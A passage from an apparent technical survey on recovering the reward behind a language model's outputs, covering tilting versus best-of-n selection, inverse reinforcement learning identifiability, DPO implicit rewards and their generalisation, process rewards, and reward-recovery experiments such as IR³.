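The observer can solve this for the reward quantile F and then compute p as q_n/(n·Fⁿ⁻¹). This is also a derivation, and it has an exact version for short outputs. The ratio q_m/q_n rises with the reward, so it ranks the responses, and the running totals of q_n in that order give F as in the previous section.

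In the toy case, best-of-2 returns A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.16, 0.33, 0.32 and 0.19. The ratios of best-of-4 to best-of-2 are 0.16, 0.65, 1.30 and 1.81, which gives the right ranking. The running totals for best-of-2 are 0.16, 0.49, 0.81 and 1, and their square roots are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The differences between successive square roots, starting from 0, are the generator's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

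Two versions of a system can be enough to rule out best-of-n, but not tilting. If the versions are best-of-2 and best-of-4, the running totals for best-of-4 must be the squares of those for best-of-2, as they are here. The two tilted systems in the table fail this test because the power relating their totals rises from 1.99 to 2.48. Even with exact probabilities, two versions of a best-of-n system reveal only the ranking and the quantiles.

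### Several experts with the same reward

The closest published results come from inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that moves between states and maximises its discounted future reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. They prove that the rewards consistent with a policy π are exactly those of the form

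f(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and v, the value of being in each state, can be any function at all. The entropy bonus amounts to a uniform generator, so what hides the reward here is not an unknown generator. The agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and its behaviour in one environment doesn't separate the two.

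They propose observing a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. Subtracting one agent's log-policy from the other's cancels the reward and leaves linear equations for the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, solving these equations gives the reward up to a single constant. With two selection strengths, by contrast, the subtraction removes the unknown generator and leaves the reward. Comparing the two agents also partly tests the assumption that they share a reward, because there may be no reward that fits both.

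*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that an observer can check to see whether two environments differ enough to recover the reward. When the two environments' transition matrices are stacked, the resulting matrix must have a rank one less than twice the number of states. On a grid of 100 squares, changing how often the agent slipped was enough to recover the reward, and so was changing only the discount factor.

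They also prove that no number of experts is enough if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the other variables. For a language model, the prompt is such a variable, because it stays fixed whatever the model writes. Adding experts would therefore still leave an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt, as tilting does.

Restricting the possible rewards can make the reward identifiable. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity was the exogenous variable, the matrix had rank 552, but identification required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, it became exactly identifiable. An observer may also be able to predict behaviour without identifying the reward. On a grid with wind, observing four experts left the reward ambiguous, but any reward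 that fitted their behaviour gave the right policy under a new wind distribution.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an observer who can choose environments with any transition probabilities can recover the reward up to scale and a constant, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. An observer of a chatbot has much less control, but may be able to stop it from giving a particular answer.

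### Removing a response

Suppose the observer can remove one response from the generator, so that the other responses keep their relative frequencies. Under tilting, the odds of one response against another are

q(y)/q(y′) = [p(y)/p(y′)] · exp[(r(y) − r(y′))/β]

This expression does not depend on the removed response, so the odds among the others stay the same and the observer learns nothing about the reward.

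Under best-of-n the odds may change, because a response's chance of winning depends on how many drafts it outranks. The table shows what the best-of-4 system returns after each removal:

| Answer | All four | Without D | Without C | Without B | Without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.063 | 0.107 | – |
| B | 0.215 | 0.327 | 0.524 | – | 0.063 |
| C | 0.416 | 0.634 | – | 0.433 | 0.420 |
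| D | 0.344 | – | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.518 |

Removing the top-ranked answer, D, leaves the odds of C against B at 1.9. Removing the bottom-ranked answer, A, raises them to 6.7, because many of the drafts B used to beat were A, and without them B rarely wins.

Removing a response z multiplies the system probability of every response ranked below it by the same factor, (1 − p(z))⁻ⁿ. Responses ranked above z get a smaller factor, which is larger for higher-ranked responses. If n is at least 2 and there are at least four responses, the top-ranked response is therefore the only one whose removal leaves the odds among the others unchanged. When any other response z is removed, the odds of the top response against y rise if y ranks above z and fall if y ranks below it. For example, removing B raises the odds of D against C from 0.83 to 1.06 and lowers those of D against A from 13.4 to 4.3. The observer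 can recover the full ranking from these changes without knowing n or the generator.

The observer can also find n from B's share after A is removed, which is 0.063 here. If the same original outputs had come from a best-of-2 system, the share would have been 0.154, and with no selection it would have been 0.220. Once the observer knows the ranking and n, the running totals give the generator's probabilities.

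These results depend on how the removal works. Telling a chatbot not to give a certain answer changes the prompt, which may change both the generator's other probabilities and the selector's scores. Filtering finished replies after selection leaves the odds unchanged under either rule. A filter that discards drafts before selection must replace them for the results to hold. If the system discards every draft of A and picks from what remains, the odds of C against B stay at 1.9, because A won only when all four drafts were A. Discarding D without replacement lowers the same odds to 1.7. An observer who assumed that the system redraws would wrongly conclude that A ranks highest.

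Economists face a similar problem when shoppers overlook some of the products on offer. The products a shopper notices correspond to the drafts, and the shopper's preferences correspond to the selector. *Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives* (2024) describes a model in which people notice a random subset of the options and choose the best one they notice. Unless every subset has some chance of being noticed, the model can fit any choice frequencies, because people may notice only one option each time they choose.

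Removing an option can also be informative. In an example from *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), everyone prefers a to b and notices each with probability one half. If people notice the two independently, they choose a half the time and b a quarter of the time. Removing a doubles the share of b. Removing b leaves the share of a unchanged, because the people who chose b had overlooked a and do not look again. According to the paper, the data may not reveal the preferences under weaker assumptions about attention. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) describes econometric work by Abaluck and Adams-Prassl that similarly infers which options people considered from asymmetric responses to changes in product characteristics.

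### Replacing the generator

Providers sometimes upgrade the language model behind a product, and they may keep the same scoring model. It might seem that whatever the old and new systems have in common must come from the selector. Under tilting, however, the comparison gives

log[q₂(y)/q₁(y)] = log[p₂(y)/p₁(y)] + constant

The reward has cancelled out, so the observer learns how the two generators differ but nothing about the selector. Any reward still fits the observations, however many systems the observer sees, because we can use the previous section's construction to find a matching generator for each system.

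*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas et al., 2022) proves a related result for agents that act over many steps. If the generator changes from p₀ to p₁, adding β·log(p₀/p₁) to the reward at each step leaves the optimal policy unchanged. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) The paper uses this result to transfer solutions between tasks, but for an observer it means that a change in the generator and a change in the reward can have exactly the same effect on the output.

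Replacing the generator of a best-of-n system is equally uninformative if the observer doesn't know how the generators differ, because any ranking can fit each system's outputs when paired with a suitable generator. Removing responses works under best-of-n because the observer knows that the remaining responses keep their relative frequencies in the generator.

Averaging over many generators can cancel out only the preferences that differ between them. Language models learn from similar text and probably share many preferences, which an observer using the average would wrongly attribute to the selector.

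### Outputs that escaped selection

Separating generator from selector is easiest when some outputs have bypassed the selector. Immunologists have separated the two this way in the human immune system. T cells recognise pathogens with receptors on their surface. Each new cell builds its receptor gene by joining randomly chosen gene segments and adding or deleting a few DNA letters at the joins, a process called VDJ recombination. Selection in the thymus then removes cells whose receptors react too strongly or too weakly to the body's own proteins. Recombination is the generator, and the receptors of the surviving cells are the system's outputs.

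Recombination often produces a gene that cannot make a working receptor, for instance because the joins shift the DNA's reading frame. The cell may then try again on its second chromosome. If this succeeds, whether the cell survives depends on the receptor made from the second gene, but the cell still carries the failed one. The failed genes have therefore undergone no selection, as *Inferring processes underlying B-cell repertoire diversity* explains for B cells, which build their receptors in a similar way.

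Elhanati, Murugan and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying selection in immune receptor repertoires*, applied this to T cells from nine people, with an average of about 200,000 distinct working sequences per person from cells that had not yet met a pathogen. An earlier analysis of failed genes gave them a model of recombination, which they used to calculate the generator's probability for each working sequence. They then defined a selection factor

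Q = P_post/P_pre

where P_pre is the probability before selection and P_post the probability after it. The logarithm of Q is the log-ratio.

There are too many possible sequences to count repeats, so Elhanati and colleagues assumed that Q is a product of separate factors for the receptor's length, its gene segments and the amino acid at each position. The fitted model correctly predicted how often pairs of amino acids occur together, although they had fitted it only to single positions. It also predicted how common sequences with a given Q are in the data, up to a Q of about 5, which covers over 90% of sequences. Above that, the observed enrichment levelled off at around 7.

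They used this plateau to estimate the survival rate. If Q is proportional to a sequence's probability of survival, which can't exceed 1, then at most about 15% of cells pass selection on average. For the accept-or-reject version of tilting in the toy example, where D's ratio is 4.27, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1/4.27, or 23%.

The sequences that recombination produces more often were also more likely to survive selection, with a rank correlation of 0.4. Elhanati and colleagues suggest that recombination has evolved to favor sequences that will pass selection. Someone who inferred selection only from how common each receptor is in the blood would therefore attribute some of the generator's effect to the selector.

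The selection factors were also very similar across donors, with correlations of about 0.9 for the amino-acid factors, even though the donors had different variants of the genes that affect which receptors should survive. Elhanati and colleagues think their model captures general features of selection but misses pressures specific to each person. An observer who fits a simple reward to a language model's log-ratios could likewise miss rare but strong preferences.

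The method requires that the failed genes are unselected and that recombination works the same way whether or not it succeeds. The second assumption matters because no working sequence appears among the failed ones. Some of the failed genes may have once worked and broken later, through mutation or sequencing errors. *Modeling and predicting the overlap of B- and T-cell receptor repertoires* estimates that such errors affect fewer than 0.5% of B-cell sequences in the relevant region, compared with 5.6% that are non-working overall. The selected sample may also be impure. *Genesis of the αβ T-cell receptor* points out that some apparently working genes are silenced or never reach the cell surface. It proposes using only apparently working genes that share a cell with a failed gene of the same type, because the cell would have died if both had failed.

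For an AI system, the unselected sample might be logged drafts or replies sent while the scoring model was offline. With enough of these, the observer knows p and can recover the reward under tilting or the ranking under best-of-n. But whether a reply skips the selector must not depend on the reply itself. If the provider skips the selector only for short replies, for example, the observer learns little from the sample about how the generator writes long ones.

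### What finite samples cost

So far the observer has known every distribution exactly. In practice they must estimate them, and the errors carry over to the reward. Suppose an observer of the toy system counts answers at two tilting strengths and wants the reward gap between A and D, which is 3, with a standard error of 0.1. The usual large-sample formula for the variance of log-odds gives the number of replies needed:

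| What the observer has | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Generator known, one version with β = 1 | 1,400 |
| Generator unknown, β = 1 and β = 0.9 | 252,000 |
| Generator unknown, β = 1 and β = 0.5 | 15,000 |
| Generator unknown, β = 1 and β = 0.25 | 469,000 |

If the two strengths are close together, the observer divides by a small number, which magnifies the errors. If the second strength is very high, A almost disappears from the output. The removal test needs far fewer replies because the effect is large. With about 150 replies from each version, the change in the odds of C against B reaches three standard errors.

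The same issue arises with several experts. Cao and colleagues note that the solution to their equations may be unique but still very sensitive to estimation errors. Rolland and colleagues show how large a margin the observer needs before trusting a rank condition checked on estimated transition probabilities.

Counting is impractical for long texts, so the observer must fit a model that assumes similar situations have similar probabilities. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) calculate how fast the reward estimate improves with more data. They consider a single expert who maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. Many rewards could explain this expert's choices, so they pick one by a least-squares rule and measure the error relative to it. Their rates therefore describe how fast the estimate approaches the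 chosen reward, which may not be the expert's actual reward.

If a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the expert's policy, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observed choices. Halving the typical error then takes about four times as much data. If the observer assumes only that the expert's action values vary smoothly with the situation, the squared error falls roughly as

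(β²·|A|/N)^(2k/(2k+d))

where |A| is the number of possible actions, d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and k measures smoothness. (Their paper writes λ for β and β for k.) With k = 2 and d = 10, halving the typical error takes about 128 times as much data. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Consecutive choices from one long sequence carry less information than independent ones, and their upper bound grows with the time the process takes to forget its starting point.

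A larger β makes the reward harder to estimate because the observer multiplies the estimated log-probabilities by β. The upper bounds assume that every action has some minimum probability, which sampling rules such as top-k violate. They also average the error over the expert's choices, so the estimate may be accurate on average but badly wrong about responses the system rarely gives.

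## Tests against held-out preferences: implicit rewards in direct preference methods

Any two distributions that cover the same responses define a log-ratio, so only outside evidence can show that a log-ratio measures what people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it possible to collect such evidence. It trains a language model on human comparisons so that β times the model's log-ratio to its starting point acts as a reward.

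In the earlier sections, an observer inferred a selector's reward from p and q. DPO has no separate selector, and the log-ratio is a reward by construction. The remaining test is whether it matches people's preferences among responses outside the training data.

### How the training works

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method, start from the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. They use the tilting inversion to replace each reward with β times the response's log-ratio plus β·log Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction. The cancellation makes the method practical, because Z(x) is expensive even to estimate. What remains requires only the probabilities that two models give to two texts. If people chose y_w and rejected y_l, the loss for that comparison is minus the logarithm of the predicted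 probability of their choice:

loss = −log σ( β·log[q(y_w|x)/p(y_w|x)] − β·log[q(y_l|x)/p(y_l|x)] )

Developers start with q equal to p, keep p fixed, and adjust q to lower the average loss. The model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

In the four-answer example, every log-ratio is zero at the start, so the model predicts each choice with 50% probability and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the developers have unlimited comparisons that follow the toy rewards, the loss with β = 1 is lowest when q is the tilted system from the first section. With β = 0.1, it is lowest when q returns D more than 99.9% of the time, but β times the log-ratios are still spaced 1 apart. The developers know β, so they know the scale of the reward, which an outside observer does not.

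Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is 3 points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.95 when it is 3 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight can ruin the model's writing. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

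The compared responses need not come from p. In one of the datasets Rafailov and colleagues used, the responses came from a model they could not identify, so they fine-tuned another model on the chosen responses and used that as p. With unlimited data, the source of the responses would not matter, because the fit determines the reward gap for every pair the comparisons cover, but with a real dataset the model must generalise from the pairs it has seen. Most of their tests measured how well the trained models write, and they left open how the method compares with an explicit reward on unfamiliar kinds of data.

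### Accuracy on new comparisons

The usual test is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the response people preferred gets the higher reward. Random guessing scores 50%. The natural baseline is an explicit reward model trained on the same data.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit rewards using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained both types on each of three preference datasets, with three random seeds, and tested them on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The two types were about equal on the same dataset, where the explicit reward was ahead in 52% of experiments, but it was ahead in over 90% on the other datasets. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average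 and 7% lower at worst.

They also changed the prompts and the responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts of a chat dataset, generated new answers with versions of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4 judge them. The implicit reward was less accurate in both cases.

Rafailov and colleagues had earlier tested the same shift from Reddit posts to news, but they measured how well the model wrote summaries. GPT-4 preferred their DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on an explicit reward. The two papers used different language models, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can write well on unfamiliar material even when its log-ratio predicts preferences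 poorly there.

A reward's accuracy matters when developers use it to label further training data. Lin and colleagues had a small DPO-trained model write new responses, ranked them with either the explicit or the implicit reward, and trained the model on the rankings. The model initially won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following. Two rounds of this process raised its win rate to 13.9% with the explicit reward but only 11.1% with the implicit reward.

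In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause. They compared implicit and explicit rewards built from the same language models with the same data and loss function, so only the way of computing the reward differed. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and three random seeds.

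In the main experiment they trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses. They tested on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, on versions of those comparisons in which GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and on comparisons from mathematics and code. They then repeated the experiment with RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, as the training data. The average accuracies were:

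| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

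Razin and colleagues define a token-level shift as a change of wording that keeps the meaning similar, and they include the switch to a different mathematics dataset. Implicit rewards did worse under these shifts. When the subject changed, they did better after chat training and about the same after mathematics training, where neither type did much better than guessing. After chat training, implicit rewards were also more accurate on mathematics and code than on chat data. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes generalise better.

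The gap of about 10 points on held-out chat does not match the earlier finding that the two types are equal on familiar data. Razin and colleagues say the gap arises because the held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but not in wording. The same is true of the datasets Lin and colleagues used, so differences between the language models or training settings probably matter too.

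### Why wording matters

A smaller experiment shows the effect of wording more clearly. Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses expressing agreement, marked as chosen, and four expressing disagreement, marked as rejected. After training, both types of reward ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit rewards still ranked them perfectly, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%, meaning that they almost always ranked the paraphrased disagreement higher.

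Their explanation follows a single training step and asks how it changes the reward of some other response, ȳ. An explicit reward is the inner product of a learned vector with the network's hidden representation of the text, a list of numbers that encodes much of its meaning. If training changes only the learned vector, one step changes the reward of ȳ by

η·g·⟨h(ȳ), h(y_w) − h(y_l)⟩

where h is the hidden representation of a response together with its prompt, η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the current reward gives to the wrong choice. The tokens matter only through the representations. A paraphrase has a similar representation to the original, so its reward moves in the same direction.

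For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in ȳ and one in a training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the representations of the text before the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient. Let a be the token in ȳ and b the token in the training response. The coefficient is

ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − (probability of a in b's context) − (probability of b in a's context) + (overlap)

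where the overlap multiplies the two contexts' probabilities for each token and adds up the results. Pairs with the chosen response count positively and pairs with the rejected response count negatively.

For example, suppose two similar contexts each give "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of one half. The overlap is 0.5. If both texts continue with "Yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If one continues with "Yes" and the other with "Sure", it is −0.5. Training the model towards "Yes" therefore makes "Sure" less likely, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. This effect is especially strong between synonyms, since they are likely in the same places.

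In longer responses, the text before each position already shows whether the response agrees or disagrees. Two responses that agree then have more similar representations than one that agrees and one that disagrees, so the negative coefficients have the most effect between responses with the same meaning. This can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response and raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one, which would explain the reversed rankings.

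Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem for single-token responses, assuming training changes only the output layer. This layer has one row of weights per token, and the rows for tokens that never appear as training responses don't change. The log-ratios of two unseen tokens after the same prompt therefore stay equal, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. Under the same assumption, the explicit reward can rank unseen tokens correctly if the representations are well organised. The theorem predicts ties rather than reversed rankings, so it only partly explains the experiment, which used longer responses and trained the whole network.

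Other differences between the implicit and explicit rewards do not explain the gap. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues removed p from the implicit reward, and when they made the explicit reward depend on the representations of intermediate tokens as well as the last. A judge that uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward also relies on a language model's probabilities, but it was as robust to paraphrase as the explicit reward. The weakness seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens, so a low log-ratio may reflect a response's wording rather than what people think of its content.

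### Judging answers the model cannot write

Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must both judge good answers and write them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general.

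They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected one was another ordering of the points. On new graphs, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. When they asked the model behind the implicit reward to write cycles itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

A theorem explains how this is possible. If we tilt p with a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for all others, every correct response has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If p finds a valid cycle once in a million attempts and the factor is 2, the tilted model finds one about twice in a million.

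The log-ratio can do this because it measures how much a probability has changed, not how large it is. The theorem shows only that such a model exists, and the experiment shows that ordinary training can find one. The factor can be large. With β = 0.01, the value used in the main version of this experiment, a margin of 0.1 allows a factor of about 22,000. But perfect accuracy requires only a margin above zero.

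### Rewards for individual steps

Language models assign probabilities token by token, so an observer can also compute the log-ratio of an unfinished response. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, work out what this partial log-ratio means. Take the opening part of a response and let the generator finish it in every possible way. The average of q/p over the finished texts, weighted by how likely the generator is to write each ending, equals q/p for the opening. If r is the implicit reward of a finished text, this gives

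β·log[q(opening)/p(opening)] = β·log(average of exp(r/β) over the endings)

The right-hand side is an average that gives extra weight to the best endings. Suppose an opening leads equally often to endings with rewards of 0 and 2. The ordinary average is 1, but the formula gives 1.43 when β = 1 and 1.97 when β = 0.05. The formula approaches the maximum as β goes to zero and the ordinary average only as β becomes very large, so Yuan and colleagues' description of the partial log-ratio as an exact expectation of the final reward is strictly true only in the large-β limit.

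The reward for one step of a solution is the change in this value over the step, which is β times the log-ratio of the tokens in that step. Developers want such rewards, called process rewards, for mathematical reasoning, but labels for individual steps are expensive. One established method, Math-Shepherd, continues a solution many times from each step and counts how often the continuations reach the right answer. An implicit reward needs only a label for each whole solution. But the formula holds for any two language models, so only experiments can show whether the step rewards are useful.

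Yuan and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using only whether the final answer was correct. They then used the resulting reward as the selector in best-of-n systems on 500 test problems, scoring each solution by its worst step. They tried three generators and 4, 16 and 64 candidates. These were the average results:

| Selector | Problems solved |
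|---|---|
| None (one solution per problem) | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's own log-probabilities, without further training or p | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8% |
| Best existing reward models tested | 49.1% |
| Implicit reward trained with DPO | 50.4% |

An implicit reward trained with a different loss function solved 48.4%, still slightly more than Math-Shepherd, which required about 39 times as much computation to develop. Adding step labels to the training did not improve results further.

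The untrained model's log-probabilities alone gave more than half of the gain over using no selector. Removing p from the trained reward, which amounts to treating the generator as uniform, also did little harm, so the comparison with p contributed little in this test. Scoring each solution by its worst step may help explain this, because it avoids most of the penalty that a sum of log-probabilities imposes on long solutions. The language model had also been through preference training before the experiment. Best-of-n measures only whether the reward picks a correct solution, which it could do without identifying the step where an incorrect one goes wrong.

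The results also show that being better at judging solutions did not make a model better at writing them. When Yuan and colleagues asked the DPO-trained model to solve the problems itself, its accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. Only one version's own solutions improved, to 46.6%, and that version was the worst selector.

All the training solutions came from Llama 3.1 8B, but the implicit reward also helped select among solutions by Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found a drop to 51.5% between two mathematics datasets. Implicit rewards can evidently remain useful when some other models generate the solutions, but developers would have to test each case.

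### An objection to using the log-ratio as the reward

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, argue that replacing the reward with a log-ratio has undesirable consequences for the trained model. They define an ideal system q* as one whose probabilities match people's preferences:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = q*(y₁) / [q*(y₁) + q*(y₂)]

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this makes q* proportional to exp(r). In the toy case, the ideal system returns A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64.

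If the generator is already ideal on some prompts, q should stay equal to p there. But when q equals p, the DPO loss gives each response in a comparison a 50% chance of being preferred, although people prefer D to C 73% of the time. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving q away from p. With β = 1, it would raise the probability of D from 64% to 86%. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the same problem affects a broad family of losses that depend on the gap between the two responses' q/p ratios: any such loss that improves the system where the generator is poor also makes it worse where the generator is ideal. They also object that as β goes to zero, DPO puts all the probability on the single best response instead of approaching q*.

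A defender of DPO could reply that both effects come from maximising reward with a KL penalty, whichever algorithm is used. Whether a system should return answers in proportion to people's preferences or concentrate on the best one is a question about goals. Neither effect distorts the implicit reward. In the example where D rises to 86%, the log-ratios are still spaced exactly 1 apart, like the true rewards.

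Another of their arguments does affect the reward. Many datasets contain only one judgement for each pair of responses, so it appears that people would choose the same response every time. The loss then has no finite optimum, as with best-of-n comparisons drawn from a single batch. In the limit as the reward gaps grow, the best q no longer depends on p or β.

An explicit reward model trained on such data also has no finite optimum, because it uses the same loss. But developers apply the KL penalty in a separate stage, which still keeps the final system close to p. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with DPO does reflect p in practice, because of limits such as early stopping, so the size of the implicit reward gaps may depend partly on how long training ran. The accuracy tests would not reveal this, since they check only which response has the higher reward.

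Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids infinite gaps by using a squared loss with a finite target for the gap. It also changes the reward that the log-ratio measures to the average probability that people prefer a response to a fresh draw from p, which is a softened version of the reward quantile. In the toy case these rewards are 0.31, 0.51, 0.70 and 0.84, so the gaps shrink towards the top although the true rewards are evenly spaced.

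Hu and colleagues propose dropping the implicit reward. One of their methods fits q(y₁)/[q(y₁) + q(y₂)] directly to people's choices and adds a separate penalty, KL(p‖q), for moving away from the generator. When the penalty is very weak, q approaches q*, and log q alone equals the reward up to a constant. An outsider who computed the log-ratio for such a system would find rewards of 0, 1.29, 2.69 and 4.39 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Treating the generator as uniform is usually a mistake, but it would give the correct rewards here.

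In a simulation with three responses and ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this method converged to those probabilities when the penalty was weak, while DPO and IPO put almost all the probability on the first response. Hu and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on real dialogue data. With GPT-4 as the judge, their method's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses more often than DPO's or IPO's did. This is evidence of how well the models write, which the earlier experiments show is a poor guide to how well their log-ratios predict preferences.

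## Controlled experiments: recovering a reward that the experimenters chose

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose a reward model, train a language model to maximise its score, and then try to reconstruct the reward from the language model's outputs before and after training. Because they know the true reward, they can measure the error directly. Human preferences are an imperfect standard for judging a recovered reward, because people disagree and a selector may reward something that people don't like.

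### Estimating the log-ratio from samples

Contrastive estimation recovers the log-ratio from samples alone. For each prompt, researchers draw one response from the system and K from the generator, shuffle them, and train a network to pick out the system's response.

Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities. If response i came from the system, the probability of drawing this set is q(yᵢ) times p(yⱼ) for each of the other K responses. This equals the product of p over all K + 1 responses, multiplied by q(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ). The product is the same whichever response came from the system, so it cancels:

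P(i came from the system) = [q(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ)] / [q(y₀)/p(y₀) + … + q(y_K)/p(y_K)]

The network gives each response a score s(x,y) and predicts a probability of exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the whole set. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the training loss is lowest when the predictions match the true probabilities for every set, which requires

s(x,y) = log[q(y|x)/p(y|x)] + c(x)

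Here c(x) can be any function of the prompt. It cancels because all the responses in a set answer the same prompt. If q is a tilted version of p, the score is r/β plus a constant, and c(x) absorbs the normalising factor Z(x).

In the four-answer example, if a set contains A twice and B, C and D once each, the probability that D came from the tilted system is e³/(1 + 1 + e + e² + e³), or 62%. With K = 1, the method is the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pairs of one system response and one independent draft, an approach that Pukdee and colleagues studied for best-of-n.

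The researchers never need to compute p or q. They also don't need any text to appear twice, because the network gives similar scores to similar texts and so combines evidence across them. The derivation works for any two distributions, so the network's accuracy in identifying the system's responses is not evidence that the system uses tilting.

### Five known rewards

*IR³* tests the method with Llama-2-7B, after supervised fine-tuning, as the generator. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on each of five existing reward models in turn. They then fitted a scoring network of 98 million parameters to about 50,000 examples with K = 4, and compared its scores with the true reward:

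| Reward model | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The Spearman correlation compares only the rankings, while the Pearson correlation also depends on the spacing between values. The paper gives an average Spearman correlation of 0.865. Its introduction gives a figure of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but in the table only UltraRM reaches 0.89.

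These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain whether the correlations were calculated within each prompt or across all prompts pooled together. It once refers to "global correlations", which suggests pooling. The difference matters because the method cannot determine c(x). Take the toy prompt and the second prompt from the section on reward tilting, where the generator already writes D 80% of the time. Both prompts have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. An observer who recovered every log-ratio perfectly would have a Pearson correlation of 1 within each prompt, but only 0.87 across the eight pooled answers.

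Pooling can also make a recovered reward look better than it is. If all the responses to some prompts have low reward, a network that gives those responses low scores will produce scores that correlate with the true reward, even if it ranks the responses to each prompt badly. Training doesn't push the network towards the right average score for each prompt, but a network that has learned to score rude responses lower than other responses to the same prompt will probably also give lower scores on average for prompts that often get rude responses.

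Another difficulty is that reward models trained for similar purposes tend to agree with each other. If RM-HH and UltraRM already had a correlation of 0.7, for example, 0.87 would be a modest improvement on guessing that the selector resembles a typical reward model. The paper does not report the correlation between these two models.

The overlap between the top 10% of responses under the true reward and the top 10% under the recovered reward is surprisingly high, at 89–93%. If both rewards followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.9, the overlap would be about 69%. The two rewards may agree much more closely on the best responses than on the rest, which would be useful for detecting reward hacking, but the score distributions might also be far from bell curves.

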